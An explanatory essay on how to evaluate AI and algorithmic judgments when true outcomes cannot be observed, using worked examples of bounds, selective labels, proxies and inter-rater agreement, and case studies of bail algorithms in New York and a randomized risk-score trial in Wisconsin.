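# Evaluating AI judgments when the true answer cannot be observed

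## Five ways in which the true answer can be missing

Researchers usually evaluate an AI system that makes judgments by comparing its answers with the correct ones. They call the correct answer to a case its ground truth, and the answer recorded in a dataset its label. But for many judgments that people now ask of AI, nobody can observe the ground truth in at least some cases. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether the defendant would have fled, and doctors who take a comatose patient off life support never learn whether the patient would have woken.

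Suppose that a model has judged 1,000 cases and that its evaluators later learn the correct answer for 600 of them. The model was right on 540 of those, or 90%. Its accuracy over all 1,000 cases could be anywhere from 54%, if it was wrong on all of the other 400, to 94%, if it was right on all of them. Every figure in that range fits the data equally well. Statisticians call the two limits bounds.

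*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives the general formula for bounding the average of any quantity that lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound is the average among the observed cases times their share of the total (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54), and the upper bound adds the share of cases with no answer (0.54 + 0.4 = 0.94). The interval is therefore as wide as the missing share, and more cases of the same sort do not narrow it. With 100,000 cases and 40% of the answers still missing, the sampling error on the 90% figure shrinks from about ±2.4 percentage points to about ±0.24, but the bounds stay at 54% and 94%.

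Only a different kind of data or an assumption can bring the bounds closer together. The most common assumption is that the answers are missing at random, so that the model does as well on the 400 as on the 600, and the interval shrinks to a single figure, 90%. A more cautious evaluator might assume only that accuracy on the 400 lies within ten points of accuracy on the 600, which gives bounds of 86% and 94%. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less believable, which Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes as a law of decreasing credibility. The statistician William Cochran considered worst-case bounds, which avoid such assumptions, for surveys with missing answers but, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), gave them up because the results were often so conservative.

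They are sometimes more useful than they look, though. Suppose every judgment is a yes or a no, and a second model was right on 510 of the 600 known cases, 30 fewer than the first. Where the two models gave the same answer, both were right or both were wrong, so those cases don't affect the difference in their accuracy. If they differed on only 50 of the 400 unknown cases, the first model's lead across all 1,000 cases is between −2 and +8 percentage points, although the accuracy of each model remains very uncertain.

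How much an evaluator may reasonably assume depends on why the answers are missing, and there are at least five different reasons.

### Outcomes that appear only after certain decisions

Suppose the 1,000 cases are loan applications and the model predicts who will default. The bank lent to 600 applicants and turned down 400, so it cannot observe whether those 400 would have repaid a loan. Researchers use the term "selective labels" when a dataset contains outcomes only for the cases that received a certain decision. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) describes the same pattern in hiring and medical testing, where employers see the performance of only the people they hire and doctors see results for only the patients they test.

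We can't observe the true answer for a single rejected applicant, but we may be able to recover an average over all applicants. Suppose that 500 applicants have a steady income and 500 do not, and that the bank lent to 400 of those with a steady income and 200 of those without. The model was right on 380 of the 400 (95%) and 160 of the 200 (80%), for the same total of 540 as before. The raw figure of 90% gives too much weight to applicants with a steady income, who are easier to predict and make up two thirds of borrowers but only half of applicants. Weighting the two groups equally lowers the estimated accuracy to 87.5%.

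This correction requires some loans in each group. It also requires the bank's choice within each group to be as good as random, meaning that the loan officers knew nothing else relevant to repayment. If they turned people down because of something they noticed in an interview and never wrote down, the correction fails. Ulichney and Coston rely on the same kind of assumption for their more elaborate estimator, and they note that it cannot be tested directly with the data.

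### Outcomes visible only through a proxy

A hospital may want to offer extra care to the patients with the greatest medical need, but its records contain only what each patient's care has cost. Every patient has a label, but that label is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the hospital wants to know. A model could predict cost perfectly and still miss sick people who seldom see a doctor.

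*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between the reliability and the construct validity of a proxy. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result. Its construct validity is the degree to which it captures what it stands for. Billing records are probably very reliable, but their construct validity as a measure of need is doubtful. Testing a model on new billing data does not settle that doubt, because the data do not record need.

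Researchers can recover a group average from a proxy if they know its error rates. Suppose that 70% of patients with great need have high costs, as do 10% of other patients, and that 34% of all patients have high costs. Then 40% of patients must have great need, because 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.34. This calculation doesn't identify which patients have great need, and it requires a source for the 70% and 10%, such as a close examination of a sample. If no examination can reveal whether a patient has great need, those two figures are assumptions.

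### Counterfactual outcomes

A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened to a case under a different decision. The standard notation gives each case two potential outcomes, Y(1) if the decision maker acts and Y(0) if not. The effect of acting in that case is Y(1) − Y(0). For the loans, where acting means lending, the bank needed only Y(1) and had it for 600 applicants. Answering a question about an effect is harder because it requires both values, and we can observe only one for each case. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

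The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates it with an imaginary family of 20, headed by Zeus, in which some members receive a heart transplant. The book gives both outcomes for each person, which no doctor could observe. Ten would die with a transplant and ten would die without one, so the average effect is zero. But the transplant would kill six people who would otherwise live, including Zeus, save another six, and make no difference to the remaining eight. Real records would hold only one outcome per person. In the example, 7 of the 13 people who received a transplant died (54%), compared with 3 of the 7 who did not (43%), so a naive comparison suggests that transplants are harmful on average, even though their average effect is zero.

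Holland's "statistical solution" is to estimate the average effect of a treatment instead of its effect on each individual. If a coin flip decides who receives the treatment, chance alone determines which potential outcome is missing. In a large enough group, the average outcome among the treated then estimates the average of Y(1) for everyone, and the average among the untreated estimates the average of Y(0). Even with a perfect trial of this kind, we could not distinguish Zeus's family, in which the transplant helped six people and harmed six, from a family in which it changed nothing for anyone.

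There may also be no fact about the individual to find. Zeus might have had a 10% chance of dying without the transplant, with nothing fixing the result in advance. In that case "he would have lived" is neither true nor false, although "his chance of dying was 10%" can still be correct. This matters for labels on single cases but hardly matters for averages over a large population, because *Causal Inference* derives the same estimates whether or not individual outcomes are fixed in advance. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) distinguishes labels that are merely unknown, which further evidence could supply, from labels that are unknowable. It uses the term "label indeterminacy" when some labels are unknowable and there is no principled way to choose among the methods of filling them in.

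### Categories that rest on expert convention

Photographs of Mars cannot show how many kinds of terrain the planet has. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a project that sorted the same pixels first into 14 terrain types and then into 5 coarser ones, and they argue that neither set of labels is right until somebody says what the classifier is for. Some borderline diagnoses have the same problem. A specialist who examines a borderline bone marrow cell has to classify it using a cutoff that varies between hospitals, and the dataset records the decision but not the specialist's hesitation. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that 94% accuracy against such labels is meaningful, but does not mean that the model matches clinical reality 94% of the time.

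With enough experts, an evaluator can estimate where a profession draws its line on average, but that is a fact about the profession. It is much less clear whether a borderline case has a true answer apart from that line, and this varies with the category. Högberg and colleagues also mention a widely used mushroom dataset that counts mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous. That convention obscures an ordinary fact, since a mushroom either makes people ill or does not.

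### Questions of value

Doctors can watch a patient who is at risk of an illness, or they can treat aggressively at once. Suppose treatment spares 10 in 100 patients the illness and gives 30 in 100 a lasting side effect. People should then favor treatment if they consider the illness more than three times as bad as the side effect, and waiting if they consider it less bad than that. Trials can establish both rates, but not how bad one harm is relative to the other. Manski, who uses the same choice as an example, says that science determines what is known about the consequences and values determine what counts as a good result.

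Philosophers disagree about whether questions of value have correct answers that are independent of what anyone thinks. If they don't, these questions have no ground truth. A survey can still measure average opinion, such as the share of patients who would accept a given side effect, but a model that predicts this share accurately is only predicting opinion.

### Measures of error

The standard performance measures all require a label for each case. Of the 600 borrowers in the earlier example, 100 defaulted. The model flagged 80 of the defaulters and 40 people who repaid. The 40 it flagged wrongly are false positives, and the 20 defaulters it missed are false negatives. These 60 errors in 600 cases give a misclassification rate of 10%. The false positive rate is 40 out of the 500 who repaid, or 8%, and the false negative rate is 20 out of the 100 who defaulted, or 20%.

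Missing labels can do more damage to these rates than to accuracy, because the evaluator no longer knows how many defaulters to divide by. Suppose the model flagged 250 of the 400 rejected applicants and passed 150. If all the flagged applicants would have defaulted and all the others would have repaid, the false negative rate over the 1,000 is 20 out of 350, or about 6%. In the opposite case, it is 170 out of 250, or 68%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives a general method for calculating such bounds, and narrows them by assuming a limit on how far rejected applicants differ from accepted ones with the same recorded characteristics.

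Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no. For example, a model might estimate the chance that each of five borrowers will default. It gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to the two who defaulted, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three who repaid. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the model ranks the cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counted as half. The model orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, coded as 1 for default and 0 for repayment. Here it is 0.15, and lower is better. Halving all the probabilities would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the ranking would be the same, but would worsen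 the Brier score to about 0.22.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the event occurs, so that about 20% of the cases to which it gives 20% turn out positive. Calibration is not enough on its own, because a model that gave all five borrowers a 40% probability of default would be calibrated, since two of the five defaulted, but would have an AUROC of only 0.5. None of these measures can reveal poor construct validity, because each is computed as if the recorded label were true.

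### Agreement and correctness

When no outcome is available, evaluators often ask several people to judge each case and measure how often they agree. Raw agreement can overstate how consistent their judgments are, because two people who both say "healthy" most of the time will often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this. Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 scans and each calls 30 of them diseased. They agree on "diseased" for 20 scans and on "healthy" for 60, so their observed agreement is 0.80. By chance alone, they would be expected to agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

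If each scan has a correct reading, disagreement limits how accurate the radiologists can be on average. One of them is wrong on each of the 20 disputed scans, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 90%. Agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy. Two other radiologists might have trained together and learned to dismiss a certain early sign of disease. If 30 of 100 scans show disease, 10 of them only by this sign, both radiologists will call the same 20 scans diseased and the other 80 healthy. Their kappa is 1, but both have missed 10 of the 30 diseased scans. A third radiologist who reads all 100 scans correctly has a kappa of only 0.74 with each of them and would be outvoted on every disputed scan. Judged by agreement alone, the third radiologist looks like the weakest of the three.

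The same holds when the raters are programs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which compares automated ways of grading AI agents, notes that disagreement statistics "cannot say which verdict is correct" and that the comparison needs a reference independent of all the evaluators. Schoeffer and colleagues likewise consider it an unverifiable assumption that experts are right whenever they agree. This assumption is least troubling where the category is a convention, because experts who agree on a borderline cell are at least applying the same rule, which may be all that being right means in that case.

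## Bail in New York: using differences between judges

Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides where the defendant will wait for trial. The judge can release the defendant outright, set bail, which is money the defendant must post to go free, or order jail without bail. Under New York law, unlike the law in most states, judges are supposed to consider only flight risk, the chance that a released defendant would fail to appear in court.

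Two judges who agree that a defendant would flee may both be wrong, like the two radiologists who had learned to dismiss the same sign of disease. But courts record whether each released defendant came back, so the judges' predictions about those defendants can be checked. Jailed defendants cannot miss a court date, so courts never learn whether they would have come back, and every bail dataset therefore has selective labels. Judges jail the people they consider most likely to flee, so the defendants without outcomes are not a random sample.

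*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such records estimates how often defendants fail to appear among those a judge was willing to release. This is slightly different from what a judge needs to know. Reweighting, which worked for the loan applicants with and without a steady income, may not help here, because it requires every kind of defendant to have a real chance of release, and judges may almost never release some kinds.

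In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) examined whether an algorithm could make bail decisions better than judges. They obtained records of New York City arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, which included release decisions for 758,027 defendants. After setting some of these aside for a final check, they worked with 554,689. Judges had released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues call this outcome "crime" in their New York results, so their headline reductions in crime are reductions in failures to appear.

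The algorithm combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. It estimates flight risk from the defendant's current charge, prior record and age, but not race. Its AUROC was 0.707 among released defendants whose cases were not used to train it.

We can learn very little from that figure about whether the algorithm would improve on the judges. Even an excellent algorithm could add nothing if judges already sorted defendants perfectly, and a poor one would help if they released people by coin flip. The judges' decisions about the riskiest defendants are more informative. They released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear. Even these releases might not have been mistakes, because the judges might have known the risk and considered jail too harsh, or they might have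 correctly released the safer half of this group.

### How contraction works

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) proposed a method called contraction, which compares an algorithm with judges without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done if released. It relies on some judges releasing many more people than others.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants from the same pool. The lenient judge releases 90, and 20 of them fail to appear in court. The strict judge releases 70, and 14 of them fail to appear. Comparing 20 failures with 14 would be unfair to the lenient judge, because jailing 20 more people, even at random, leaves fewer who can miss court.

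So the researchers shrink, or contract, the lenient judge's released group until it is the same size as the strict judge's:

1. They rank the 90 released defendants by the algorithm's estimate of their risk.
2. They move the 20 riskiest to jail on paper, which leaves 70 free.
3. They look up how many of those 20 had actually failed to appear. In this example 10 had, so 10 failures remain.
4. They compare the 10 remaining failures with the strict judge's 14.

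At the same release rate, the algorithm's choices lead to four fewer failures. Picking the 20 at random would have left about 15.6 failures on average, so the strict judge did only slightly better than chance.

All the outcomes in this calculation are on record, because all 90 defendants were free. The only counterfactual it requires is the outcome if a released defendant had been jailed instead, which is certain because people in jail cannot fail to appear. But to assess a policy that releases 95 of the 100, the researchers would need outcomes for at least five of the ten people whom the lenient judge jailed, and they have none. If the policy released the same 90 and five others, they could say only that between 20 and 25 people would fail to appear. Contraction therefore does not work for any policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. In the New York data, the most lenient fifth of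 judges released 82.9% of defendants, so contraction cannot assess policies that release more than that.

The 10 remaining failures come from a joint policy in which the lenient judge jails ten people and the algorithm selects another 20. Acting alone, the algorithm might have released some of the judge's ten, whose outcomes are unknown. Suppose it would have released three of them and jailed three more of the others instead. There would then be at most 10 failures among the 67 released people with known outcomes and at most three among the rest. The total could not exceed 13, which is still fewer than under the strict judge. If the algorithm would have released four of the judge's ten, the total could reach 14, and its advantage over the strict judge would no longer be certain.

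### What the comparison assumes

Two judges can be compared only if they see similar defendants. New York did not use a lottery to assign defendants to judges, so Kleinberg and colleagues compared only judges who had sat in the same borough and courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week. They used the 577 groups with at least five judges, which averaged 909 cases and about 13 judges each. Within groups, defendants' average characteristics did not appear to vary systematically with the judge's leniency. The researchers could not check unrecorded characteristics, but those should also balance out if the court calendar determines who hears a case.

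A harder problem is that judges differ in what they notice. A judge can see things that are not in the algorithm's data, such as the defendant's demeanor and clothing. Suppose the lenient judge is unusually perceptive, and the ten people she jailed had low-risk records but were about to leave the state. The group she released would then be safer than one would predict from its records, and the low number of failures after contraction would be partly due to her judgment. To attribute that low number to the algorithm, Kleinberg and colleagues must assume that released defendants with the same predicted risk are, on average, equally risky whether a lenient or a strict judge released them.

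They tested this by training a second model only on defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges. If those judges had screened out hidden risks, the model should have predicted too few failures among the people whom stricter judges released. Its predictions were about right on average and across the range of risk. The researchers also compared the same judge's cases across courthouses and dates. After adjusting for predicted risk, they found no detectable relation between the judge's leniency in a given setting and how many released defendants failed to appear. Both tests use only released defendants, but those are the only defendants contraction needs.

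It also matters whether judges care about anything besides failure to appear. A judge who jails someone for fear of violence rather than flight will look incompetent in a comparison that counts only missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. In one of their simulations, releasing defendants by predicted flight risk also lowered rearrests by 11.1% and rearrests for violent crime by 15%. This suggests that judges weren't accepting more missed court dates in exchange for less crime, though arrest is only a proxy for crime.

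Finally, the certainty about jailed defendants depends on treating bail as a choice between jail and release. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) compares release without payment with money bail, so each group's outcomes under the other decision are missing. A defendant who posts bail goes free with a financial reason to return to court, so the record of someone who paid nothing doesn't show what that person would have done with money at stake. Kleinberg and colleagues combine the possible decisions into release or no release, and report that handling bail differently makes little difference to their results.

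### What stricter judges achieved

The researchers divided the judges into five groups by leniency. Compared with the most lenient group, the other four had release rates 6.6, 9.6, 13.5 and 22.3 percentage points lower. On average, these stricter judges jailed 13.0 points more defendants, which reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. If they had started from the most lenient group's decisions and jailed additional defendants in order of predicted risk, they would have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 6.3 points more. Jailing the full 13.0 points more in this way would have reduced failures to appear by roughly 33%.

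The reason is that the stricter judges jailed many people with low predicted risk. The second most lenient group jailed another 6.6% of defendants compared with the most lenient group. The algorithm would have chosen all of these from the riskiest 12%, but only a third of the judges' additional detentions came from there, and the rest came from throughout the risk range. The second group cut failures by 9.9%, which it could have achieved by jailing only another 2.8% of defendants if it had followed the algorithm's ranking. Even the strictest group could have achieved its reduction with about half of its additional jailing.

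This largely rules out the charitable explanations for judges' decisions about the riskiest 1%. If judges ranked defendants well but disliked jailing people, the additional people jailed by stricter judges should have come mainly from the top of the risk range. If the stricter judges had good reasons, invisible in the data, for jailing people with low scores, the defendants they released should have done at least as well as the contracted group, but those defendants did worse.

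All of this is about choosing additional people to jail. But much of the interest in such algorithms comes from the hope of jailing fewer people, and contraction is of limited use for that.

### Filling in outcomes for jailed defendants

The best-known figures from the New York study come from a different simulation, in which the algorithm ranks all defendants and releases the safest, including some whom judges had jailed. According to the working paper's abstract, this could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.8% without changing the jailing rate, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 42.0% without increasing failures. The introduction gives slightly different figures of 24.7% and 41.8%, and the version published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018 gives 24.7% and 41.9%. Unlike the contraction results, these simulated gains depend on outcomes that nobody observed.

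Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in, or impute, those outcomes. They used the actual outcomes for defendants whom a judge had released, and for jailed defendants they used the failure rate of released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. They trained the model that estimated these rates on different cases from the model that ranked the defendants. If one model had done both, an error that made a jailed defendant look too safe would have led to that person's release in the ranking and also made their imputed failure rate too low.

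One of their examples shows the weakness of imputation. Suppose judges notice gang tattoos, which the data omit, and never release a young defendant who has one. If such defendants are especially likely to flee, the imputed flight rate for young people in jail will be too low, because it comes entirely from young people without tattoos.

How much this matters depends on where the gains come from. Suppose the algorithm would jail ten people whom judges released, five of whom failed to appear, and release ten people whom judges jailed. If similar released defendants failed to appear 10% of the time, the researchers would impute one new failure and count a net saving of four. Only the new failure is a guess, because the five prevented failures are on record. The benefit would disappear only if at least five of the ten newly released people missed court, a failure rate five times that of similar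 released defendants.

In the New York simulation, too, most of the gain came from jailing high-risk people, which requires no imputation. Kleinberg and colleagues also tried a much more pessimistic assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. For example, of 100 defendants with a predicted risk of 20%, judges in general might jail 30 and the most lenient judges ten. If the 30 go free, ordinary imputation gives six failures. The pessimistic assumption gives 14, which is all ten of those the most lenient judges would jail plus 20% of the other 20. Under this assumption, the simulated reduction in failures shrank to 58% of the main estimate, and the reduction in jailing to 44%. That still leaves about 14% fewer failures or 19% fewer people in jail.

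In a national dataset, where "crime" also included rearrest, the main simulation gave smaller gains of 18.8% and 24.5%. All these figures assume that judges would follow the algorithm every time. Records of past decisions can't show whether they would, which is a reason to run trials like the later one in Wisconsin.

Other researchers have filled in the missing outcomes differently. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a method that assigns the bad outcome to cases that several decision makers consistently reject. This treats agreement among judges as evidence that they are right. For a defendant whom nearly every judge would jail, it is roughly the opposite of copying the outcomes of similar people who went free. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging, 2026) compared five ways of handling such cases in Pennsylvania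 bail records, using three kinds of model. All five rely on assumptions that nobody can verify, and the choice among them sometimes affected the predictions more than the choice of model did.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If a judge released everyone, we could observe every defendant's outcome. No such judge exists, but differences between real judges allow a rough estimate of what we would see. In the earlier example, 14 of the 70 defendants released by the strict judge failed to appear (20%), as did 20 of the 90 released by the lenient judge (22.2%). If the failure rate keeps rising in a straight line with the release rate, it will reach 23.3% when everyone is released. About 23 of the 100 defendants would then fail to appear, including about three of the ten whom the lenient judge jailed.

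Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used differences between New York judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct among Black and white defendants. They needed these averages because a gap in release rates might reflect a difference in risk. Knowing a group's average risk lets researchers work out how judges treat defendants who would behave the same way. With the figures above, the lenient judge released 20 of about 23 people who would miss court, or 86%, and 70 of about 77 who would not, or 91%. Repeating the calculation for each racial group shows whether defendants with the same behavior have the same chance of release. Arnold and colleagues found that two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City remained after this kind of correction.

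The straight line is an assumption. Even a lenient judge would not release the last ten defendants, so the failure rate might jump among them. If all ten would have failed to appear, the true figure is 30%. The error can't be larger than the share of defendants whom the most lenient judge jails, so the method is much safer where some judges release nearly everyone.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) applied a similar method to a large mid-Atlantic city where judges already received an algorithm's recommendations but often overrode them. To find out whether the overrides helped, they compared the misconduct rate (failure to appear or a new arrest) among the defendants each judge released with the rate that would result from following the algorithm strictly at the same release rate. If a judge releases 70% of defendants, the algorithm would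 release the 70% with the lowest risk scores. The judge has jailed some of those people, so their outcomes are missing. The researchers therefore looked only at defendants below the algorithm's cutoff score, and extrapolated across judges to estimate how many would commit misconduct if all of them were released.

Judges who override the algorithm only because they want to jail more or fewer people should do exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison. But overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it, apparently by using information that it lacked. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. In a survey, the judges who beat the algorithm gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate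 judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

The results held up when the researchers changed the shape of the extrapolation. They also held up when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated bounds for everyone else, which removes the most doubtful step.

Contraction would give misleading results if lenient judges were better than strict ones at using unrecorded information. In this study's mid-Atlantic city, some judges were clearly better at this than others, but they were spread evenly across the range of release rates. If New York is similar, differences in skill would mostly average out within each leniency group.

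### Bounds that allow for unrecorded information

One can use differences between judges without extrapolating. Of the lenient judge's 100 defendants, 20 failed to appear and ten have no outcome, so between 20 and 30 would have failed to appear if everyone had been released. The strict judge's records alone give a much wider range, from 14 to 44. But both judges drew defendants from the same pool, so apart from chance variation, the lenient judge's narrower range applies to both. Since 14 of the strict judge's released defendants failed to appear, between 6 and 16 of the 30 that judge jailed would have failed to appear too.

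*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, by Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, extends this reasoning to groups of defendants with the same recorded characteristics. Its bounds allow for judges who know things that the data omit. The authors note that, by contrast, the estimates of an algorithm's failure rate by Lakkaraju and Kleinberg and their colleagues are single values from the range that the data permit.

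Where differences between decision makers don't narrow the range enough, researchers can add an assumption about how far the unobserved cases differ from the observed ones, and vary it until their conclusion fails. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy did this with loan applications to an Australian bank. A conventional analysis suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. The researchers calculated how much applicants without loans would have to differ from those with loans for that gap to disappear, and left readers to judge whether a difference that large was plausible. The factor of five in the swap of ten defendants is also a breakdown point, meaning the value at which a conclusion fails.

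Bounds can also reveal mistakes by individual judges. Of the 30 people the strict judge jailed, at most 16 (53%) would have failed to appear. Suppose she also released a different group of defendants, 65% of whom failed to appear. Then she jailed the safer group and released the riskier one, even if the rate among those she jailed was the full 53%. No level of risk tolerance and no private information can explain that, unless she considers a missed court date more serious in one group than in the other.

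*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a formal test for such mistakes. It checks whether a judge's decisions are consistent with weighing costs and benefits consistently and predicting risk accurately, using both the recorded data and, as UChicago Crime Lab (2024) explains, additional information that only the judge can see. If they are not, the judge must be making systematic errors. At least 32% of New York City judges failed the test, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share of judges who make systematic errors may be higher, because the bounds can be too wide to reveal a judge's mistakes, even when there are many.

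### Comparing algorithms on accuracy and fairness

A court that already uses an algorithm may want to know whether a fairer one would be just as accurate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) describes an algorithm by its error rate in each of two groups, such as Black and white defendants, and by a measure of unfairness, such as the difference between the groups' jailing rates. An algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other algorithm using the same information does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one.

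Missing outcomes make this frontier hard to locate, but a firm conclusion is sometimes still possible. Suppose an algorithm jails everyone with a certain drug charge and releases everyone who has missed court before. Judges released 90 of 100 defendants with the drug charge, and 10 of those 90 failed to appear. The outcomes for the 10 they jailed are unknown, so between 10 and 20 of the 100 would fail to appear if all were released. Judges released 60 of 100 defendants who had missed court before, and 45 of those 60 failed to appear, so between 45 and 85 of the 100 would. The algorithm therefore jails at least 80 people needlessly and releases at least 45 who fail to appear, which makes at least 125 errors in 200 cases. Reversing its two rules would produce at most 75. If the same figures hold in each of two racial groups, the reversed algorithm is more accurate for both and jails as many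 people in each as the original, whatever the defendants jailed by judges would have done.

Real comparisons are rarely so one-sided. Liu and colleagues show how to check whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the existing algorithm on the frontier. The existing algorithm and its alternatives must be scored on the same set, since it would make no sense to assume that a jailed defendant would flee when scoring one algorithm but appear when scoring another. If no set puts the existing algorithm on the frontier, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under every possible set.

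This result requires no assumption about why judges jailed some people and released others, but it applies only to certain measures of accuracy and fairness. For other measures, Liu and colleagues estimate the frontier by assuming that jailed and released defendants with the same recorded characteristics would behave alike, as in the New York imputation. Their October 2026 draft does not yet apply either approach to real data, so it is not yet known how often bail records contain enough information to show that a better algorithm exists.

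## Bail in Wisconsin: a randomized trial of a risk score

Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, tested how judges use an algorithm's predictions, which could not be learned from the New York records. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county ran a trial with the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School in which judges received a risk score in a random half of cases and decided the other half without it.

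At a first hearing in Dane County, the judge (officially a commissioner) chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no money up front. Some defendants given cash bail pay it and leave, while some given signature bonds stay in jail because another authority, such as immigration, has asked the jail to hold them. Cash bail in Wisconsin is therefore not the same as jail in the New York study.

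The score is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, a points system that dozens of jurisdictions have adopted. It uses nine factors covering age, the current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates the risk of failing to appear and the risk of new criminal activity from 1 to 6, and flags defendants with an elevated risk of violent crime. A second set of rules, which reflects local policy and resources, turns these ratings into a recommendation. Judges in the treated half received all this on a paper printout (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*).

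*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. These interim data cover about 40% of the enrolled cases, and the researchers present their results as an illustration of a method, not as the trial's final findings. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of these cases, but judges imposed it in only about 25%, whether or not they saw the printout. Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 70% of the time without the printout and about 76% of the time with it.

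### Comparing error rates that nobody can observe

Ben-Michael and colleagues check each decision against what the defendant would do with a signature bond. A false negative is a defendant who gets a signature bond and then offends, and a false positive is one who gets cash bail but would not have offended with a signature bond. The labels are again selective because court records show the false negatives but not the false positives, so neither half of the trial gives an overall error rate.

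The difference between the two error rates is another matter. Suppose the results for every 100 defendants were as follows:

| | Signature bond, behaved | Signature bond, offended | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the score | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| Judge with the score | 66 | 14 | 20 |

The effect of the score on errors follows in five steps:

1. False negatives fall from 15 to 14, a drop of 1.
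2. Chance alone decided which defendants went into which group. In a large trial, the number per 100 who would behave with a signature bond is therefore the same in both groups. Call it *b*.
3. Each of these *b* people either got a signature bond and behaved, which the court recorded, or got cash bail, which was a false positive. There are therefore *b* − 60 false positives without the score and *b* − 66 with it.
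4. Subtracting one from the other removes *b*. False positives fall by 6.
5. Total errors fall by 1 + 6 = 7.

If *b* is 70, judges make 25 errors without the score and 18 with it. If *b* is 80, they make 35 without it and 28 with it. The table is compatible with any value of *b* from 66 to 85, so the error rate without the score could be from 21% to 40%, but the rate with the score is always 7 points lower. Unlike contraction, this calculation requires no assumption about what different judges notice.

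People who consider one kind of error worse can give it more weight. If unnecessary cash bail is half as bad as an offense by someone with a signature bond, the score reduces the total harm by 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 instead of 7. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) shows that the same result follows from two figures that evaluators often collect anyway, the share of people who are released and the share who are released and then offend. With equal weights, the change in total errors is twice the change in false negatives minus the change in the share released. In the example, that is 2 × (−1) − 5 = −7.

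### What happened when judges saw the score

In the real data, judges made slightly more errors when they had the printout. Shin, in *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reports increases of 1.8 percentage points in false negatives and 2.4 points in false positives. The total increase of 4.2 points has a standard error of 3.6, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +11. The score could therefore have helped a little or done considerable harm, but a large improvement is unlikely. The interim data also showed no sign that the printout made judges better at choosing when to override the PSA.

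In the final results, released in January 2024, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*) found that the printout moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among defendants with a rating of 5 for new criminal activity, 45% received signature bonds when judges had the printout, compared with 58% when they did not. But among all defendants, the two groups did not differ significantly in new criminal activity (28% with the printout and 27% without), missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

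Equal outcomes in this final comparison do not prove that judges made the same number of errors. If the printout had led judges to give signature bonds to harmless defendants who would otherwise have faced cash bail, false positives would have fallen while crime stayed the same. But days in jail would probably have fallen too, and they did not.

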